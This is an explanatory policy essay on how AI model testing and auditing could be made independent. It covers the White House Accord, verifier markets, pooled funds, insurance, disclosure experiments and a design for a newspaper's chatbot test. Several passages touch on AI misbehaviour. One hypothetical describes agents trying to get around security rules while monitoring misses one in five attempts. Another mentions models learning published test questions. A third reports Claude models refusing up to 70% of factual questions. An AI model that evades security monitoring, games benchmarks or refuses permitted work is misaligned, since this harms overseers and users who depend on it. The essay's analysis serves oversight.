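Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which is part of SpaceX, signed the White House Accord on 29 September 2026. It asks them to set up internal controls, have outsiders assess those controls and let an independent committee of the board review progress. The accord has no penalties, and Duball reports that nobody announced a way to enforce it, though Trump called it "morally binding".

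*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports the dates that the companies have since agreed to, based on a White House statement. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form a team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, each is to set minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold a board committee meeting. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, so a company can meet the December deadline for hiring one just by signing a contract. It could also set its standards after it knows who will judge them.

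In November two professional auditors published criticisms of the Accord. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that it doesn't define who may carry out an assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. A firm could help design a developer's safety controls and then assess them. It could also agree to a very narrow assessment, and customers could mistake a pass for a general endorsement. She wants minimum qualifications, disclosure of commercial ties and outside checks on the quality of assessors' work.

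In Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), Patrick Sullivan of the audit firm A-LIGN argues that a credible market also protects careful auditors from competitors who undercut them by doing the work badly. His argument fits the case of Gujarat, where factories paid too little for a proper audit.

Both firms would gain from stricter rules. Schellman already sells accredited AI assessments, as the article discloses, and a requirement for formal accreditation could keep out small evaluation organisations that compete with established audit firms. Even so, the missing definitions are a real gap. Desai also concedes, against her firm's interest, that assurance firms like hers need technical evaluators' knowledge of how models behave, and that neither background alone qualifies someone to assess every part of an AI system.

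If the Accord is as loose as Desai describes, a developer could fulfil its promise by hiring an auditor it had helped to create. Kalkar and colleagues report that Anthropic has already worked with the consulting firm Accenture to set up an evaluation practice.

### Whether competing verifiers would lower standards

The idea behind IVOs comes largely from the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield, who calls it "regulatory markets", and the policy writer Dean Ball, who calls his version "private governance". The government decides how safe AI systems must be, and private verifiers compete to check them. Supporters argue that officials know less about the technology than developers do and that fixed rules soon become outdated. They say verifiers are closer to the work, and that one with better tests should win more business. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* compares a good assessment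 to a crash test, because the verifier examines the product itself instead of checking the company's paperwork.

LawAI accepts much of this reasoning but objects to letting developers select and pay their verifiers. A developer may value a quick, favourable report more than a better test. If one verifier becomes known as lenient, the others may have to relax their standards or lose customers. Standards could fall gradually in this way without anyone agreeing to falsify a result.

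Supporters reply that a licence sets a minimum standard, because a verifier can't sell worthless certificates for long if the government can put it out of business. Fathom criticises OpenAI's policy proposal for letting developers hire their own auditors without government licensing or rules on financial independence.

Whether verifiers keep to the minimum standard depends on how often the government checks their reports. Suppose a verifier writes two reports a year, leniency earns it an extra $3 million a year, and losing its licence would cost it $30 million. Suppose also that a check always exposes leniency. If officials check 5% of reports, a lenient verifier has about a 10% chance of losing its licence in a year. That is an average cost of $2.9 million a year, slightly less than it gains from leniency. If officials check 10% of reports, the average cost rises to $5.7 million, and leniency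 loses money.

The FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Department order a further assessment to reproduce or validate a finding, but wouldn't require it to. If officials waited for a verified model to cause a disaster, they might never learn which verifiers were lenient, because even a dangerous model may go years without causing one. In Gujarat, the power to strike off dishonest auditors wasn't enough to keep audits honest. Licensing can prevent a decline in standards only if officials regularly repeat some of the verifiers' work.

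Fathom acknowledges that a competitive market works better for voluntary verification than for compulsory verification. It wants verification to be compulsory for catastrophic risks, the risks the FRONTIER Act covers.

### A common fund

Another design would let developers pay for assessments without paying their own assessors directly. Under the Tech Policy Press plan, each leading developer would put about 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI into a common fund. A company spending $19 billion to $100 billion a year would contribute roughly $10 million to $50 million, which the plan compares to the audit fees of large American companies. The fund would choose the assessors, pay them and rotate them after a set period.

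An assessor who wrote a harsh report would lose nothing as long as the fund was satisfied with the work. Contributions would also rise automatically as developers spent more on AI, whereas donations can stop. Fathom reports that Anthropic's policy framework also supports pooled funding and safeguards against developers seeking out lenient evaluators.

Developers could still influence the fund. Under the plan, their industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, would bring together the founding members and provide the first money. The people running a fund that relies on voluntary payments have to worry about losing its biggest contributors, and assessors who get most of their income from the fund may notice that concern. Pressure would then shift from individual assessors to the people who choose them.

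Under the plan, an independent non-profit would run the fund, with advice from industry and civil society. The plan also proposes a protected channel for assessors to report interference, and sanctions for companies that retaliate. A compulsory levy would be stronger protection, because a developer couldn't stop paying when it disliked a report. Congress could build on the registration fee that the FRONTIER Act already charges large developers.

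### Compulsory insurance

LawAI proposes requiring developers to buy liability insurance. An insurer that underestimates a developer's risk loses its own money, because it charges too little to cover the claims it later pays. It therefore has a reason to hire honest assessors and to charge careless developers more or refuse to cover them. A verifier paid by the developer has no such reason to care about harm to other people, especially if the law protects it from lawsuits.

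Organisations have combined insurance with inspection before. After a steam boiler exploded at a German brewery in 1865, more than 20 entrepreneurs founded an association to inspect and insure boilers, according to Tech Policy Press. The association grew into the TÜV organisations, which now inspect products from cars to medical devices.

Unlike a single boiler explosion, an AI disaster could cause more damage than any insurer can pay for. Suppose an insurer has $2 billion of capital and covers a developer whose model has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $100 billion of damage. The average harm is $100 million a year, but the insurer can't lose more than its capital, so its average loss is at most $2 million a year. A measure that halved the risk would save the public an average of $50 million a year but the insurer at most $1 million, so the insurer would have too little reason to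 insist on it.

Governments could reduce this problem by making insurers share large risks or by requiring them to hold more capital. American nuclear power companies already share the cost of a major accident through an industry-wide arrangement. Even so, insurance seems better suited to harms that are frequent or limited enough for insurers to estimate and pay for. Tech Policy Press adds that insurance needs clear liability laws, since an insurer risks little if nobody can successfully sue the developer. Insurers also compete for customers, but one that ignores a serious fault to win a developer's business bears at least part of the cost.

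### Auditors assigned by the government

None of the five schemes has a regulator assign the auditor. In the Gujarat experiment, the combination of regulator-assigned auditors, fixed fees and repeat measurements made false reports much rarer.

The FRONTIER Act comes closest to letting the government choose the auditor, because the Commerce Department could require a licensed IVO to prepare an extra report. Officials might be able to use this power to pick a different IVO from the one the developer chose, though the bill doesn't say so directly.

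The main worry is that an administration that wants American AI companies to succeed could assign gentle auditors to its favourites and harsh ones to companies it disliked. The White House's growing involvement with the Commerce Department's AI testing centre makes this more than theoretical. Licensing doesn't avoid the problem, because the Commerce Secretary would also appoint the official who licenses IVOs under the FRONTIER Act. Drawing auditors at random from a published list would leave officials less room for favouritism, though they would still decide who was on the list.

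### One bad finding under each scheme

An auditor might discover that a developer's monitoring software misses one in five attempts by its AI agents to get around security rules. The developer might have promised in its published framework to monitor its agents, but not specified how well the monitoring must work.

In Illinois, the auditor could truthfully report that the developer had complied with the law. The weakness might still appear in the report's assessment of internal controls, but the developer could redact the details to protect its cybersecurity, as long as it described what kind of information it had removed and why. The developer would not be fined, because it had done what it promised, and it could hire a different auditor the following year.

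Under the Accord, the finding would go to the company and eventually to its board committee. The directors might insist on a repair, but if they didn't, outsiders might never hear of the problem. Under Connecticut's pilot, the company would probably not get a certificate, but it could avoid the assessment by not taking part. The EU's evaluators might miss the fault if they tested only the model, because the fault is in the software around the model.

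Under the FRONTIER Act, a licensed IVO would send its finding to the Commerce Department and the developer on the same day. The developer would have 14 days to say what it planned to do, and the IVO another seven to give its opinion of the plan. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer would have to send that opinion to the department and publish the report with redactions. If the IVO thought a catastrophe was imminent, it would have to alert the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours, and the Secretary could suspend use of the model.

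The outcome is less certain if the fault is serious but disaster isn't imminent. The bill would fine a developer up to $1 million a day for failing to respond, but it sets no specific penalty for responding with a refusal to fix the fault. The rules it requires on "circumstances mandating corrective action" might fill this gap. If they don't, officials could order another assessment, but it might only find the same fault.

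With a common fund, the developer couldn't punish the assessor by hiring someone else, so the finding would be more likely to remain unchanged. The fund couldn't order a repair, though, unless a law gave it that power or its members agreed in advance to accept its decisions.

An insurer would account for the fault in the developer's premium. Suppose the fault doubled the chance of the $100 billion disaster in the earlier example. The insurer's average loss would rise by at most $2 million a year, and it might raise the premium by about that much. If better monitoring cost $10 million a year, the developer would save money by paying the higher premium and not fixing the fault, even though the average harm to the public had risen by $100 million. The public might not learn of the fault, since insurers don't normally publish their assessments of customers.

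An assigned auditor would report to the regulator, and the developer couldn't replace that auditor with a more lenient one. The regulator could tell the next auditor to test the monitoring software again, whichever firm the draw selected. But officials who wanted to protect the company could leave the report unpublished and take no action.

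## Disclosure, editorial safeguards and tests that others can check

None of these schemes covers a newspaper that reviews a chatbot. A newspaper can't easily change its owner, but it can limit how much a conflict of interest affects its findings. The easiest way is to tell readers about the conflict, and many outlets do little else. In experiments, though, disclosure has sometimes made advice worse.

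### When disclosure backfires

*The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) tested the effects of disclosure using jars of coins. Each of the 147 students was either an estimator or an adviser. Estimators saw each jar for about ten seconds from three feet away and earned up to $5 for guessing its value accurately. Advisers examined the jar closely, knew that every jar held between $10 and $30, and wrote down a suggested value for an estimator.

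Some advisers earned more when the estimator guessed accurately. Others earned more when the estimator guessed too high, and for half of these groups a bold note under the advice told the estimator so. Cain's dissertation, also called *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, gives the results for jars worth $18.16 on average:

| | Adviser paid for accuracy | Adviser paid for high guesses, not disclosed | Adviser paid for high guesses, disclosed |
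|---|---|---|---|
| Average advice | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Average guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Average error of a guess | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Estimator's earnings per round | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |

Disclosure raised the advice by $4. Estimators moved only about $2.50 further from the advice than before, and that change could have been due to chance. The average guess under disclosure was almost exactly right, but this was a coincidence, because people with no reason to exaggerate tended to guess low. Individual guesses were less accurate, and estimators earned less, although the drop in earnings narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

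Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2011), in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect*, examined two explanations for why disclosing a conflict can make advice more biased. Advisers who expect listeners to discount their advice may exaggerate to compensate. They may also feel less guilty about misleading someone who has been warned. Disclosure again increased bias when 261 people estimated the prices of four houses that had sold for about $190,000 on average. Advisers with a conflict suggested about $236,000 without disclosure and $255,000 with it. A direct replication also found more biased advice with disclosure, but little sign that disclosure made the estimators less accurate.

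Cain and colleagues didn't think that disclosure always harms the people it should protect, as a passage in Decision Science News' *Honesty, No longer the best policy?* shows. The advisers in their study couldn't avoid the conflict, but Sah and Loewenstein (2014), in *Nothing to Declare*, let advisers choose between a payment scheme with a conflict and one without. Of the advisers who knew that their choice would stay hidden, 63% accepted the conflict, compared with 33% of those who had to disclose it. With disclosure, the people they advised were more than twice as likely to get the right answer.

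Some conflicts of interest in AI testing are easier to avoid than others. A reporter can't do much about investments held by the news outlet's owner, so disclosing them may do only harm. But a reporter can decide not to buy shares in a developer, and an evaluation organisation can turn down a contract. Disclosure rules should do more good in those cases.

The adviser's profession may also matter. Sah (2019), in *Conflict of interest disclosure as a reminder of professional norms*, found that disclosure could reduce bias where people expected advisers to put clients first, and increase it where they expected self-interest. Journalists and evaluators would want to be in the first group. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, are sceptical of experiments with encouraging results, because many of them make the adviser's lying unrealistically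 obvious. Deck and Tracy, in *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, ran a coin-jar experiment in which advisers had reputations to protect. They suggest that compulsory disclosure can still make matters worse, and may be unnecessary where advisers compete for clients.

Evidence on readers is mixed too. *The Conflict-of-Interest Discount in the Marketplace of Ideas* (Barrios, Lancieri and colleagues, 2025) found that economists and members of the American public trusted a research finding 28% less on average after learning of a conflict of interest. But *Effect of revealing authors' conflicts of interests in peer review* (John, Loewenstein and colleagues, 2019) found no such effect in actual peer review at a medical journal. The trial covered 1,480 manuscripts and randomly assigned which reviewers saw authors' declared conflicts. Reviewers who saw the declarations rated papers 2.74 out of 5 on average,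 compared with 2.70 among those who didn't, and ratings were no lower even for papers with a declared conflict.

The reviewers believed they could correct for a conflict once they knew about it. Perhaps people discount a finding when a survey draws their attention to the conflict, but forget to when they are busy judging the work itself. If so, a disclosure line above a chatbot review will change fewer minds than its writers expect.

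### What a useful disclosure contains

Readers who see the disclosure "This newspaper has a partnership with OpenAI" learn that a tie exists, but have to work out for themselves how it might have affected the article. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guide to reporting randomised trials, says that authors should declare their conflicts and also any steps they took to keep those conflicts from influencing the design, conduct, analysis or reporting of the trial.

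Barrios and colleagues found that trust fell by 52% when a company that supplied data kept the right to review the results, and rose by 12% when it gave up that right. The size of a payment mattered less. A consulting fee of $10,000 lowered trust by 37%, and one of $1 million lowered it by 44%. These figures measure trust, so they can't show how biased the research was, but they suggest which facts readers want. A good disclosure statement identifies which result would benefit whom, and who could see or change the findings before publication.

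An ownership disclosure should probably be short. *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026) tested notes telling readers that a news article had involved AI. Only detailed notes reduced trust, while both detailed and one-line notes led readers to check sources more. About two-thirds of participants still preferred the detailed version. Readers might react differently to a note about ownership, but one line at the top with a link to the details would suit both readers who want the details and those who don't.

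*Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard form for reporting AI evaluations. An audit card records who did the testing, what they tested and how, what access and resources they had, who chose and paid them, and who reviewed the work. Testers also have to justify their methods and state their assumptions and limitations.

Staufer and colleagues scored 20 evaluation reports from 2023 to 2025 on a scale from 0 to 2. The reports averaged 1.25 for describing what the testers had examined, 0.35 for access and resources, and 0.15 for integrity, which covers selection, pay and conflicts of interest. Only three reports, all from developers, scored above zero for integrity, and they mostly described contracts with the people who provided human comparison scores. The seven reports by METR, Apollo Research and government institutes all scored zero for integrity. METR has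 since published much more about its terms.

The scores measure how fully a report describes the work, not how good the work was. A report could get full marks for review by stating that nobody had reviewed it and explaining why. Readers also cannot detect a lie from the card alone, and small testers may not have time to fill one in. The card's main benefit is that readers can spot a blank space more easily than a missing paragraph.

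### Changing who controls the work

Disclosing a conflict of interest does not change who controls the coverage. Recusal can keep a reporter who owns shares in an AI developer from reviewing its products, but it does little when the newspaper's owner holds the stake, because any replacement on staff works for the same owner. The newspaper can hire an outside tester, but its editors would still choose the tester, the subject and the headline.

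An owner who dislikes a test can also wait and cut the testers' jobs a year later. To prevent this, the newspaper could give several years of testing funds to a board that the owner can't dismiss. OpenAI's promise of independence to TBPN includes no such arrangement. But even a protected budget runs out, and the testers may become more cautious as its renewal approaches.

The Guardian has a stronger arrangement. Its parent company is owned by the Scott Trust, which dates from 1936 and exists to protect the newspaper's independence. No shareholder takes dividends, and an endowment of more than £1 billion can cover losses. An investor in a developer therefore can't buy control of the newspaper. But the trust doesn't prevent other conflicts. The parent company signed a licensing deal with OpenAI in February 2025, and any large endowment that holds broad investment funds probably owns some shares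 in technology companies. Few newspapers could copy the model, because few have a benefactor willing to both give up a newspaper and fund it.

Consumer Reports, an American non-profit that tests products for the public, takes no advertising, which removes the pressure that seems to have affected the personal finance magazines. It anonymously buys the products it rates from ordinary shops, so manufacturers cannot supply specially prepared samples. It does earn commissions when readers buy through some retailer links on its website, which gives it a mild reason to recommend products that those retailers sell.

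The rule that testers buy products at retail is easy to apply to chatbots, since a subscription costs far less than a car. But it protects less than it does for cars, because the developer can still change the chatbot after the sale or treat one account differently. A tester's account should look like any other customer's. The rule cannot cover pre-release tests, because nobody can buy a model before its release.

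In 2025, Consumer Reports tried to clone a speaker's voice with six voice-cloning products, using publicly available recordings. Four of the products had no technical safeguard against cloning a voice without the speaker's consent. Anyone with an account and a recording could have run the same test.

A journalist at Consumer Reports also asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini which car to buy, using a deliberately weak prompt. The chatbots nearly always suggested the very reliable Toyota Grand Highlander Hybrid, but also several cars that rank well below the top for long-term reliability. Gemini attributed another outlet's reporting to Consumer Reports. The test has a conflict of interest that the no-advertising rule can't remove, because Consumer Reports sells car ratings and used its own to judge products that might replace them. It also compared the suggestions with other organisations' reliability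 ratings, and it blamed much of the problem on the prompt.

### Tests that a sceptic can repeat

The students guessing the value of the coin jars had little chance of catching an adviser who exaggerated. Readers of a chatbot test can have a much better one if the tester publishes the right material. Each practice exposes a different kind of bias:

| Practice | What it can expose | What it can miss |
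|---|---|---|
| Publishing the plan before the test | Changing the questions, settings or scoring to suit the result | A plan that favoured one product from the start |
| Holding some questions back | A model that has learned the published questions | Unfair questions in both sets |
| Releasing prompts and raw answers | Lenient marking and unrepresentative quotations | Answers that the tester left out |
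| Promising to publish every result | Tests that someone shelved | Tests that nobody announced |
| Having someone else repeat the test | Invented results and undisclosed settings | Biases that both testers share |

The first practice prevents a large bias. Suppose three chatbots are equally good and a tester tries five different sets of questions. The tester's favourite has a one in three chance of coming first on any set, so it has about an 87% chance of winning at least one of the five. By reporting only a set that the favourite won, the tester can usually declare it the winner without misgrading any answers.

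AI tests are rarely repeated. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) collected about 100,000 published results on 5,816 models. For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a score, and 96.5% of the results lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test. When several organisations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than the paper's 5% threshold about half the time. Different settings could explain many of those gaps, so a failed replication isn't proof of bias.

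The EvalEval Coalition, the research community behind that project, asks developers to publish the settings that most affect whether a test can be repeated. These settings include how much reasoning the model could do, how long its answers could be, how many attempts it had and which version of the testing software ran the test.

Even full test settings don't help if the product has changed. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, and want findings to lapse once the assumptions behind them no longer hold. None of the 20 reports that Staufer and colleagues studied said when its findings would become obsolete. Sometimes readers can't tell which version of a product the testers used. The announcement of NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) lists 11 chatbots but gives a version number for only one.

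Testers can include an open-weight model as a control, because they can keep a copy that never changes. If a second tester gets the same score for the control but a different score for a commercial chatbot, the chatbot has probably changed. If the control's score also differs, a difference in the testers' methods is a more likely cause.

Outsiders can't see whether secret questions, like those on Scale AI's leaderboards, are fair. Before the test, a tester can publish a digital fingerprint of the questions, a short code that software calculates from the file. When the tester releases the questions, anyone can recalculate the code and confirm that nobody has changed them. Until then, an outside expert could inspect the questions in confidence.

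However, the questions stop being secret once they are used, because a tester who puts a question to a chatbot on the developer's servers sends it to the developer. FrontierMath's holdout set addressed a related problem by keeping the solutions from OpenAI. But a developer can work out the answers to easier questions itself, so the safest holdout questions are those that have not yet been used.

### When rivals test each other

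Testers with opposite interests can also check one another. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's public models, with some of the usual safeguards relaxed, and both published the results that August. Anthropic found that OpenAI's o3 behaved as well as or better than Anthropic's own models overall, but that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were too willing to help with simulated misuse. OpenAI found that Anthropic's Claude models resisted some attacks well and others less well. In a test of factual accuracy, the Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of the questions, while OpenAI's models answered more and made more mistakes.

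Each company's praise for its rival's model is the most credible part, since the company had a reason to withhold it. The criticisms are harder to weigh because a company that builds a test while improving its own model may already have fixed the faults the test detects. The rival's model can then look worse even when the company scores it fairly.

Averaging rival companies' scores can cancel each company's bias toward its own model, but not a bias they share. Suppose two rival models both deserve 70 points for safety. Each company gives its own model five points too many and the other's five too few, so each model gets 75 from its maker and 65 from its rival, which average to the correct 70. Now suppose both companies also add five points to every score because they want the public to think AI is safe. The averages rise to 75. The models still tie, as they should, but both look safer than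 they are.

Rivals may also go easy on each other, since each knows the other will publish too. Publishing at the same time prevents retaliation in that round, but not in the next. Each company also needs the other's permission to test its models. In August 2025, before the results came out, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's general access to Claude in a dispute over Anthropic's terms of service, though it said access for safety tests would continue.

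News outlets could use opposed interests without any such agreement. A publisher that is suing OpenAI and a show that OpenAI owns have opposite reasons to slant a review of ChatGPT. If both found the same fault, that would be stronger evidence than the same finding from two publishers suing OpenAI.

### How a newspaper could test its owner's chatbot

Suppose a newspaper's owner has invested in the developer of a chatbot, and the newspaper wants to compare that chatbot with two rivals. The 40-question test by Which? is a possible model. The organisation's experts marked the answers for accuracy, relevance, clarity, usefulness and ethical responsibility, then combined the marks into a score out of 100.

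This newspaper needs a stricter design. With only 40 right-or-wrong questions, a chatbot that is right 80% of the time could easily score anywhere from 68% to 92%. A combined score would also let the newspaper help A by giving more weight to whatever A does best. It should use more questions and one main measure, the share of answers that are correct. It could proceed as follows:

1. A university team with no ties to the three developers collects several thousand questions from readers, removes those without a checkable answer and publishes the file's fingerprint. The numbers from a later public lottery determine which 400 questions the team selects, so nobody can choose questions that suit A. The team writes the answer key before anyone asks a chatbot.
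2. The newspaper publishes its plan, including the dates, subscriptions, settings and treatment of refusals. The plan counts any gap of less than seven percentage points as a tie.
3. Reporters buy ordinary subscriptions through accounts that don't reveal their employer. Over two days they put 300 of the questions to A, B, C and an open-weight control, starting a new chat each time and saving every answer. Nobody uses the other 100 questions.
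4. During the same two days, the university team puts a random 60 of the 300 questions to all four from its own accounts.
5. Outside graders mark the answers without knowing which chatbot wrote them. They also guess the author, and if they are right much more often than chance would allow, the newspaper reports that the marking wasn't really blind.
6. The developers get the same two days to point out factual errors, and the newspaper publishes their requests. The owner sees nothing before the readers do. On a date fixed in the plan, the university releases all the answers and marks, even if the newspaper has dropped the story.

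The article could open with this disclosure: "Our owner has invested in the maker of chatbot A and gains if readers choose it. Neither the owner nor any developer could change the results." It could then link to an audit card with the remaining details.

The work is manageable. The main test produces 1,200 answers, so a grader who spent two minutes on each would need about 40 hours.

If A scored 84%, B 81% and C 70%, the newspaper would have to report that A and B had tied and that C had done worse, because with 300 questions chance alone could easily produce a three-point gap. Any reader could point out that a headline calling A the winner contradicted the published plan. Readers could also mark the answers again to check for lenient marking, and compare them with the university's to check whether any were invented.

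A year later, the newspaper could test the updated chatbots on the 300 published questions and the 100 unused ones. If chatbot A scored 95% on the published questions and 80% on the unused ones, it would probably have learned some of the published answers, but a gap of five points could be luck.

The newspaper could still help A by running the test just after A's developer released a better model. Announcing a fixed annual test date would prevent that.
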